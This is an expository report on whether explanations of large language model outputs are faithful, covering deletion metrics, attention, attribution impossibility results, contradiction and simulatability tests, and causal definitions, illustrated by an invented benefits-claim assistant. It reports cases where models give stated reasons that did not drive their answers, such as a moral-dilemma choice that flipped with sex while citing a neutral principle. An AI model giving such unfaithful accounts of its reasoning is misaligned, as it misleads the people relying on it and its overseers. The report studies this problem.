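# Faithful explanations of transformer outputs and the evidence offered in their place

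## What it means to explain a model's output

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People increasingly use these models to help make decisions, including decisions about other people, and anyone who receives the output may want to know why the model produced it. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its output. Faithful explanations are hard to obtain and hard to check for large transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. Users therefore often get something else with the answer, such as a reason in the model's own words, a citation, a confidence figure or a list of similar cases. These can be useful, but they may have little to do with what produced the output.

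The subject here is explaining single outputs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this local explanation in *Explainability for Large Language Models* and distinguish it from global explanation, which aims at a broad understanding of how a model works.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in each layer. At every position in the text, several "attention heads" read the lists at that position and at all earlier ones, give each a weight, and add a weighted mixture to the list at the current position. Attention is how a word late in a letter can pick up information from a name near the beginning.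 A feed-forward network then works on each position separately and adds an adjustment of its own. If $h_\ell$ stands for the list at one position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $f_\ell$ is what the feed-forward network adds. The running total has a name, the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that it is the only channel through which the parts of the network pass information between layers and positions.

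A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. They change with every input, while its weights stay fixed after training.

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as a simple readout from the final state of the stream. The software around the model then picks one token. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that this is typically done by sampling (a random draw that follows the probabilities) or by taking the most probable token. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats.

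When the software samples its output, the same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a causal account can explain at most why an answer had the probability it had, and the rest is chance. The additive structure also means that every attention head and every feed-forward network can contribute to a given word's score. A complete causal account is always available in a trivial sense, as a printout of all the activations, but nobody could use it.

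When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model starts a new computation. It processes the conversation again, with its answer now part of the input, and produces a likely continuation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees a connection between this second computation and whatever drove the first. The model could construct a reasonable explanation from the answer alone.

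### The example of a refused claim

In a fictitious case, an assistant that runs on a large language model reads the file on a person's benefit claim and recommends that the caseworker refuse it. The assistant cites an eligibility rule, states 90% confidence, and shows 20 similar past claims, 17 of which the office refused. The file also contains a note that the claimant missed an appointment. The cited rule has nothing to do with appointments, and the recommendation does not mention the note.

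The case and its numbers are invented, but researchers already study fairly similar systems. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which language models read service plans and case notes. The models could help caseworkers trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially as cases grew more complex. The study concludes that the models should assist caseworkers, not replace them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) is closer to the invented case. A model must approve or deny a request after seeing three similar past cases, and must name in one sentence the criterion its decision rests on. In some comparisons, the experimenters change only the recorded outcomes of the past cases.

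### Four questions behind "why did it say that?"

A caseworker who asks why the assistant recommended refusal could be asking any of the following:

1. What caused the output?
2. What justifies it?
3. Where did its content come from?
4. How far can one rely on it?

Asking what caused something means asking what made a difference to it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) builds its framework on the assumption that "why?" questions request causal information, and ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An example is whether the assistant would still have recommended refusal if the claimant had kept the appointment.

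A justification addresses whether the recommendation is good. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that a justification "explains why a decision is good" without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) similarly distinguishes good reasons for a decision from the actual reasons for it, and adds that the two may coincide. Philosophers have made this distinction for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor. A tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce one. The Chancellor introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, and neither the merits of the policy nor a sound public case for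 it would reveal that.

The refused claim could be a similar case, in which the explanation cites a valid rule but the missed appointment caused the refusal. The comparison does not require a language model to have motives. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a reason can explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone, and a stray note in a file could be that sort of reason for an output.

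There is disagreement about which of these two questions people have in mind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want an account at the level of content, "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense", rather than a trace of activations. A language model can supply such reasons. The paper adds that humans do not report their neural activity when they explain themselves either.

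Caseworkers have no use for activations, but the argument's step from there to justification is too quick. "Did the missed appointment make a difference?" is a question, in ordinary words, about both content and cause. A reason can make an answer make sense without having influenced it. The comparison with people doesn't solve this problem. If people also produce tidy accounts of decisions they reached in other ways, that seems a reason to be more cautious about their accounts too.

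Official guidance mixes the question of what justifies an output with the question of how the system produced it. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, says the primary aim of explaining an AI-assisted decision is to justify the result to the person it affects. Yet under "rationale explanation", one of six types it lists, the guidance asks organisations to show how the system behaved to get to the outcome. One stated purpose is to let people challenge a decision if they think its reasoning is flawed. A justification that played no part in the outcome serves that purpose poorly, because the person would be challenging reasoning that didn't produce the decision.

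Where an output's content came from is a separate question, and "attribution" is an ambiguous word for it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes two research communities that use the word differently. One means finding a source that supports the output (corroborative attribution), and the other means finding the training data that influenced the model to produce it (contributive attribution). For example, if a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres wide, any sound astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the page was in the training data. Conversely, methods for tracing influence can pick out training documents whose content is irrelevant to the answer. When an assistant reads a file, the content may instead have come from that file or from a document retrieved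 along with it. Influence is causal, so the question of origin overlaps with the question of cause. But a supporting source alone does little to explain why the model produced the statement, a point Worledge and colleagues make about citations generally.

Reliance is the most practical of the four. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes users in high-stakes settings who want to know how a model reached its answer so that they can decide whether and how to rely on it. But people can often decide how far to rely on something without knowing how it works. Most people trust a thermometer because of its record and could not explain its workings. The ICO's list also covers this, under "safety and performance", which includes accuracy and reliability. The reasons for a particular decision come under other headings.

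### Which question each item addresses

The eligibility rule in the example addresses justification. If the rule is in force and covers the facts of the claim, refusal is warranted, and the caseworker can check this without knowing anything about language models. The citation also partly addresses the question of origin, because it points to a text, but it does not show whether the model drew on that text.

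The 90% figure only helps someone decide how much to rely on the assistant's recommendation. It is useful for that if such figures match how often the assistant is right, even if the assistant reached its recommendation in an absurd way.

The 20 past claims are harder to classify. They can help the caseworker decide how far to rely on the recommendation, since they indicate what the office usually did with similar claims. They also offer a justification, that similar claims should be treated alike, but it is a weak one if the earlier refusals were mistakes. If the past claims were part of the model's input when it produced the recommendation, they may also be part of the cause, because the 17 refusals may have pushed the model towards another. If separate software looked them up afterwards, they had no effect on the recommendation. The caseworker may not be able to tell from the screen which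 of these happened.

The assistant does not offer the note about the missed appointment in answer to any of the four questions, but the note may still have tipped the recommendation. Suppose it did, and suppose the rule does apply, so that refusal is correct. Relying on the note could still cause harm later, because the assistant may well recommend refusal for the next claimant who missed an appointment, to whom the rule does not apply, and may cite the rule just as confidently.

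### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation would have to mention the note if the note made the difference. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating the two. They wrote that a faithful explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". The wording "what led the model to its output" is deliberately a little broader, because a stray note can lead to an output without being part of anything one would call reasoning.

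They worried about people mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same point about doctors, who may choose the wrong treatment if they accept an unfaithful explanation without checking it.

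People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When people judge an explanation's quality, they are judging its plausibility. A caseworker would presumably find "the claim fails the eligibility rule" a much better explanation than "the claimant missed an appointment", but the second might be the faithful one.

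Work on fabricated content often uses "faithful" in another sense, to describe an output that agrees with the user's input (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2025). A summary can be faithful to a document in that sense even when the model's account of how it wrote the summary is false. Only faithfulness to the model's own process matters for explanation.

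### Changing the input to find causes

If reading does not help, one can try ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the model to see whether the output changes. The simplest input ablation is to delete the note and compare the probability of a refusal with and without it. For the model, Ferrando and colleagues describe overwriting one component's activations with zeros, with an average over other inputs, or with the component's values on a different input. They prefer to call this "intervention" because it replaces the activations rather than removing them.

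A counterfactual input alters the original in chosen respects to show how the output would change. Here, it could be the same file with a note that the claimant attended. This is often a better test than deletion, because a file with a passage missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Deletion can also miss a cause because, as Zhao and colleagues note, removing one feature at a time assumes the features are independent. If a second letter in the file also mentions the missed appointment, deleting either passage alone might not change the output, even though the missed appointment could still be the cause.

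*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness by the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that actually were. It uses a second language model to rewrite the inputs into realistic counterfactuals. Formal tests of this kind have their own difficulties, but a benefits office could understand the basic comparison.

### Proxy evidence

An explanation can be useful and still reveal nothing about what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a fictional system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will make better decisions because they will trust the answers whose highlights look sensible. But they will also form false beliefs about which parts of the input the model used, since the highlights are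 random.

This report uses "proxy evidence", which is not a standard term, to mean evidence that bears on whether to rely on an output but does not show what produced it. Sun uses "proxies" differently, for the indirect measures researchers use to assess faithfulness when they cannot observe a model's decision process. Under this report's definition, the 90% figure is proxy evidence, and so are the 20 past claims when they are presented only as a record of what the office did.

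When the assistant cites the eligibility rule as the one that applies to the claim, it offers proxy evidence that the caseworker can check against the regulations. But if it says it recommended refusal because of that rule, it is making a statement about cause, and the caseworker cannot use the regulations to check whether that is true.

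## How faithfulness is defined and tested

Checking a causal claim requires tests on the model, and the definition of a faithful explanation does not supply any. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. Nobody has a separate, readable record of the process to compare with an explanation. In their 2020 survey of the field, Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers instead tested for properties they believed a good explanation should have, and that these tests were often inconsistent with one another.

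### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests back to three assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing:

1. Two models make the same predictions exactly when they use the same reasoning process (the model assumption).
2. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions exactly when its reasoning is similar (the prediction assumption).
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest (the linearity assumption).

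A method is unfaithful under the model assumption if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, and under the prediction assumption if it gives different explanations for two almost identical claims with the same outcome. The linearity assumption makes it sensible to highlight words and then delete them.

The assumptions are better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. One counterexample shows that a method isn't always faithful, whereas a proof would require checking a huge number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that the literature had filled up with such disproofs. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and there will always be inputs on which the two differ. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed degrees of faithfulness instead, for a given model and task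 or for a given region of inputs. A benefits office might learn that the assistant's explanations are usually faithful on simple income cases but often unfaithful on files with missing paperwork, which is more useful than knowing only that they sometimes fail.

They also reject testing a model's explanations by comparing them with ones that people wrote for the same cases. The human explanations reflect how the model should decide, and wrong decisions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do.

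### Outputs that vary between runs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the assumptions do not hold for large language models. A model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so the model assumption, taken literally, implies that the same model may use different reasoning processes on different runs.

Tests can fix much of this by comparing how often the model gives each answer, or the probabilities behind those rates, instead of comparing single answers. Suppose the assistant recommends refusal in 82 of 100 runs on the original file, and in 47 of 100 runs when the file records that the claimant attended the appointment. A single run on each file would provide little evidence, but a gap of 35 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

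The varying explanations are harder to deal with. Suppose the model gives the eligibility rule as its reason in 60 of the 82 refusals and incomplete paperwork in the other 22. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the computation that led to the answer was essentially the same in all 82 runs, so the rule and the paperwork can't both be the full reason for it. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, what led to the refusal may have differed between runs, and a test would have to examine each run separately.

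The word "similar" in the prediction assumption is hard to apply. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that changes in spacing, capitalisation or punctuation can alter a model's output, even when a person would call the inputs identical. They want researchers to measure this sensitivity separately. In the benefits office example, one could reformat the file in several ways that should not matter and measure how much the refusal rate changes before deciding whether 35 points is a lot.

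### Deleting the highlighted words

Many explanation methods highlight the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for such highlights. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its answer $j$ on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

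$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the highlighted text removed. Comprehensiveness is high if the model becomes much less confident without the highlighted text. Sufficiency, somewhat confusingly, is good when it is low, because the highlighted text alone then gives nearly the same probability as the full input.

Suppose the assistant gives refusal a probability of 0.82, and the explanation highlights a passage about the claimant's income, to which the eligibility rule applies. The probability is 0.78 without that passage and 0.70 with only that passage. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.04, which is poor, and sufficiency is 0.12, which is fairly good. The income passage is nearly enough to produce a refusal by itself, but this refusal hardly depended on it. A caseworker who saw only the sufficiency figure would overestimate how much the refusal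 depended on the passage.

Some methods give every word a score instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They compared four kinds of score. Attention scores are the model's own attention weights. Gradient scores measure how fast the output changes as a word's numerical representation changes. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the input. Random scores served as a baseline. These are the results on movie reviews:

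| Score | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with the words people highlighted, so it is the most plausible of the four methods, but LIME does better on both deletion measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These two measures also disagree with each other on five of the seven datasets, where gradient scores beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency. The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's, so the numbers may not carry over, but there is no obvious reason to expect the measures to agree better on larger models.

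Large models make the deletion test harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still predict a sentiment when the text no longer contains any words that express one, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer. They accept that an unchanged prediction can count as evidence that the highlights were unfaithful. But the highlighted words may have mattered, and the model may have guessed the same answer without them. The deletion test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

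### The dispute over attention

Attention weights did poorly in these tests, which fits an argument that began in 2019 and became known by the phrase "attention is not explanation". The weights look like a ready-made explanation because the model already computes them and they are easy to draw as a heat map over the text. Some researchers had treated them as inherently interpretable.

As Jacovi and Goldberg recount the dispute, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention maps that went with similar decisions on the same input. They reasoned that if quite different maps are compatible with one decision, none of them can be the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this approach. They trained whole new models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention, and argued that some attention maps carry useful information about a model. Jacovi and Goldberg think Jain and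 Wallace relied on the prediction assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter more on the model assumption, so the evidence could not settle the matter for both sides.

DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention probably has a poor record because a network mixes its inputs together before attention weighs them. A large weight on the position of the word "appointment" may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the file, so it does not show that the word itself mattered. An attention map may still correctly explain a particular output, but it has to pass the same tests as any other explanation.

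### What the impossibility theorem proves

Shapley-style scores have a stronger mathematical basis. A feature's score is the average change it makes to the output when the input's features are added to a baseline one at a time, in every possible order. SHAP is the best-known method of this kind. Integrated Gradients, a related method, adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

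Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about all methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ for all the features add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score is what it would be for its own function alone. In that simple case the two properties together fix every score:

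$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula does not measure how the output responds to a small change in the feature. Consider a model whose refusal probability depends only on income. If the probability is 0.60 for this claimant and also averages 0.60 over the baseline, income gets a score of zero. Yet near the claimant's income, the probability could rise steeply with every extra pound, fall, or stay flat. In all three cases, the function's values at incomes far from the claimant's can be chosen to keep the average at 0.60.

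The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, there must be a range around the person's value within which the feature can vary, and the baseline must include some values outside it. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Now let someone use the score alone to decide between two hypotheses, such as "this feature has no effect nearby" and "it has one". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

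$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, which is a demanding standard. The theorem does not prove that SHAP is wrong about any particular model, and for linear models the scores are right. The theorem covers continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues write that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values, but a note that is either in the file or not has only two values, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

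Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

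*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* presents a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To avoid this problem, it proposes scoring groups of features together, such as two letters that mention the same missed appointment.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a remedy, specifying what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. If ten pixels might contain a watermark and the limit on how fast the output can change is known, about 20,000 evaluations detect a dependence on those pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms. That is a lot of computing for one explanation, but the caseworker's question about the appointment is far narrower. Answering it takes only two versions of the file, each run often enough to estimate a rate.

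### Contradicting the stated reason

Free-text explanations often contain things that are not in the input, so there may be nothing to delete. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, test them by contradiction. The model answers a question and an explanation is at hand. A second language model writes a statement with the opposite meaning. The experimenters add this statement to the question, ask again, and measure how far the answer shifts. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), writes the score as

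$$S = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

where $X$ is the question, $E$ the explanation and $\neg E$ its opposite. In its example, the question is whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the question includes the statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the answer becomes yes, and the explanation counts as faithful.

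Chuang and colleagues support their score with a theoretical analysis, but the magnet example illustrates a weakness. The added statement practically contains the new answer, so a model that follows instructions may repeat that answer regardless of how it reached the old one. If someone tells the benefits assistant that the eligibility rule does not apply to this claimant, it may well recommend approval, even if the missed appointment caused the original refusal. The test would then confirm the wrong explanation, because it shows only that the model responds to the reason when someone raises it, not that the reason influenced the original answer.

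Chuang and colleagues also use the score as a target, repeatedly rewriting the explanation to raise it. This favours explanations whose denial changes the answer. Some of these will be faithful, but an explanation can score equally well by giving a rule that would have decided the case on its own, whether or not the model used it.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. Researchers call this simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their test goes as follows:

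1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters select a counterfactual input that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the counterfactual, and the experimenters compare both guesses with its answer.

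The difference between the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) measures how much explanations improve the accuracy of predictions about a model's behavior, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A value of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

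Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models made the predictions. Averaged across subjects, NSG was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't improve the predictions or made them worse.

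Explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, termed "highly misleading", made up 5–15% of the total, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't account for both answers, and the explanation did not mention sex.

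Some unpredictability comes from models that don't answer consistently. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest score a predictor could reach if it always knew the model's most likely answer. Qwen3-32B scored 36% against a ceiling of 78%, and gemma-3-27B-it scored 35% against 91%. Randomness explains part of the shortfall, but both models achieved less than half of the possible gain.

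### Whether helping prediction is reporting the cause

An explanation could help predict a model's behavior without containing any information about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning text that only the model itself has seen. The Gemma models don't write any reasoning text and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

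Models' own explanations had only a small advantage over those from other models. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model with no access to the computation it was explaining. Such explanations may often be accurate, since models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria, but they are educated guesses. Most of a high NSG therefore can't count as evidence of self-knowledge, though this might not matter to a user who only wants to predict the model.

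A wrong explanation can also predict well if the feature it cites correlates with the real cause. Suppose most claimants who miss appointments also fail the eligibility rule. An explanation that cites the rule will then help a caseworker predict most refusals, even if the missed appointments cause them. Only claims from people who missed appointments but met the rule, or kept appointments but failed it, would expose the mistake. Mayne and colleagues take their counterfactuals from real data, which is sensible because artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients. But real data contain few cases that break a strong correlation. Their rule that a counterfactual may differ in at most two features helps if the dataset has such a case.

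The predictor may not use the explanation at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test items so that the classifier was right on half of them, which meant that always giving the correct label would score 0.5. With no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, the predictor still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. It was solving the task itself and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed the score little. When the experimenters hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation was the name of the hidden category, which contains no information about how the classifier works.

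NSG avoids the crudest versions of these problems because it subtracts the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and the predictor sees the model's original answer in both cases. But Poché and colleagues show that a gain in accuracy can come from information unrelated to how the model decides.

A faithful explanation may also score badly because it is too technical for the predictor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. On that view, the score depends partly on who is predicting. Successful prediction seems to be good evidence that an explanation captures something about the model's behaviour, but weak evidence that it names the cause of a single output. A caseworker deciding whether to rely on the assistant mostly needs an explanation that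 captures its behaviour, while a claimant who wants to know whether the missed appointment counted against her needs one that names the cause of the output in her case.

### When the tests disagree

Two tests can disagree and both be right. The income passage in the example was nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, so a measure of sufficiency would correctly score it high and a measure of necessity would correctly score it low. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time (2026)* uses three metrics, including NSG, on the grounds that each captures a different aspect of faithfulness.

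Some metrics classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful, but they often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning? (2026)* compares two of these metrics on explanations for common-sense questions. They disagreed on between 36% and 54% of the items, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if each metric had decided by coin toss.

The choice of metric can also affect broader conclusions, such as whether explanations improve with model size. Mayne and colleagues found that they did among smaller models, but saw no clear trend among the proprietary ones. They cite earlier studies that found improvement, mixed results and, in Matton's case, deterioration. Those studies used different models, tasks and metrics, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

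*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests faithfulness metrics by editing models so that the reasons for their answers are known. One model's knowledge is altered so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another's so that London is. Both models should then answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which a metric that scores at random will do half the time. The paper tests seven metrics on four tasks and two fairly small models, and all seven often fail to beat this random baseline.

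The seven included a form of simulatability in which the predictor has to guess the answer to the original question. This would fail because "because Berlin is" and "because London is" both point to the answer no. A counterfactual question such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?" should separate the two models, so the result shouldn't count directly against NSG. The planted reasons are also open to doubt. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava alter the model's knowledge by putting the false fact in the prompt, and the model could still answer no for some other reason.

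Without a ground truth, there is no neutral way to decide which metric is right when two conflict. Researchers who look for explanations inside the network face a related problem, because several circuits can pass the same test. Sun concludes that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks and applications. Anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" should therefore name the test it passed and the inputs used. Agreement between several tests is stronger evidence if the tests have different weaknesses. Contradiction tests can reward mere obedience and deletion tests can produce unnatural inputs, so an explanation that passes both is more credible than one that passes two kinds of deletion test.

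It also helps to ask a narrower question. People can agree, within a margin of error, on whether the missed appointment raised the probability of refusal in this file, even though they may not agree on whether the assistant's explanation as a whole is faithful.

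## Why a causal explanation is hard to obtain

Comparing two versions of the file can show that the missed appointment raised the probability of refusal, but not how. A full causal explanation would also show what the model computed from the note and how that affected the answer. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can read every number it computes on the file, change any of them and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Many commercial models don't allow such access, but this is only part of the difficulty, because researchers struggle to explain open models too.

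### What counts as a cause

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that, roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Changing the note to record a kept appointment is an intervention if nothing else in the file changes. Comparing claimants who missed appointments with those who kept them doesn't meet this condition, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

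The same standard applies inside the model. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a causal mechanism as a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). On the strictest definition it discusses, an explanation has to trace a complete pathway from input to output, which most early work on language models does not do. For example, researchers found attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what followed an earlier "A". A complete account would also explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another one.

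### Two pathways that are each enough

Changing one thing at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose two pathways inside the assistant lead to refusal, one from the missed appointment and one from the claimant's income, and either is enough. Let $A$ and $B$ equal 1 when the appointment pathway and the income pathway are active, and let $R$ equal 1 when the assistant recommends refusal. Then

$$R = A \lor B$$

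where $\lor$ means "or". Both pathways are active on this file.

| Switched off | $A$ | $B$ | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| Appointment pathway | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Income pathway | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Approve |

Two pathways in a transformer may each be sufficient to produce the same output, which philosophers call overdetermination. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

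In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with it. Under their test, a researcher may set other variables to values they did not have, provided that the outcome still occurs while the suspected cause keeps its actual value. The full condition is somewhat stricter. Here, the researcher sets $B$ to 0. The assistant still refuses while $A$ is 1 and approves when $A$ becomes 0, so the appointment pathway is a cause. The income pathway is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

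In 2015 Halpern proposed a simpler version, in which the researcher may hold other variables only at their actual values. Changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is held at 1, and vice versa, so neither pathway is a cause by itself. Changing both flips the outcome, and no smaller change does, so the pair is the cause and each pathway is part of it. The two versions differ on what counts as a cause, but the missed appointment is relevant under both. That seems right, because the claimant has reason to object to the appointment pathway even if her income would have led to the same recommendation.

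Backup pathways are slightly different. Suppose the income pathway switches on only when the appointment pathway fails. As before, removing the appointment pathway alone leaves the refusal in place. But the income pathway was inactive in the actual run, so the researcher can hold it at 0 and then remove the appointment pathway. The assistant now approves, so both versions of the definition count the appointment pathway as a cause by itself.

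Researchers can hold a component fixed in a real network by recording its activations in the normal run and keeping them at those values. It is hard to know which components to hold or remove together. The small version of GPT-2, an early language model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads. These can form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three, and more than $10^{43}$ groups of all sizes.

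This kind of redundancy does occur in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They identified three connections that seemed important. Removing any two from the otherwise intact model cut accuracy to between 31% and 32%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. But removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or above, so a test that removed connections one at a time would have missed all three.

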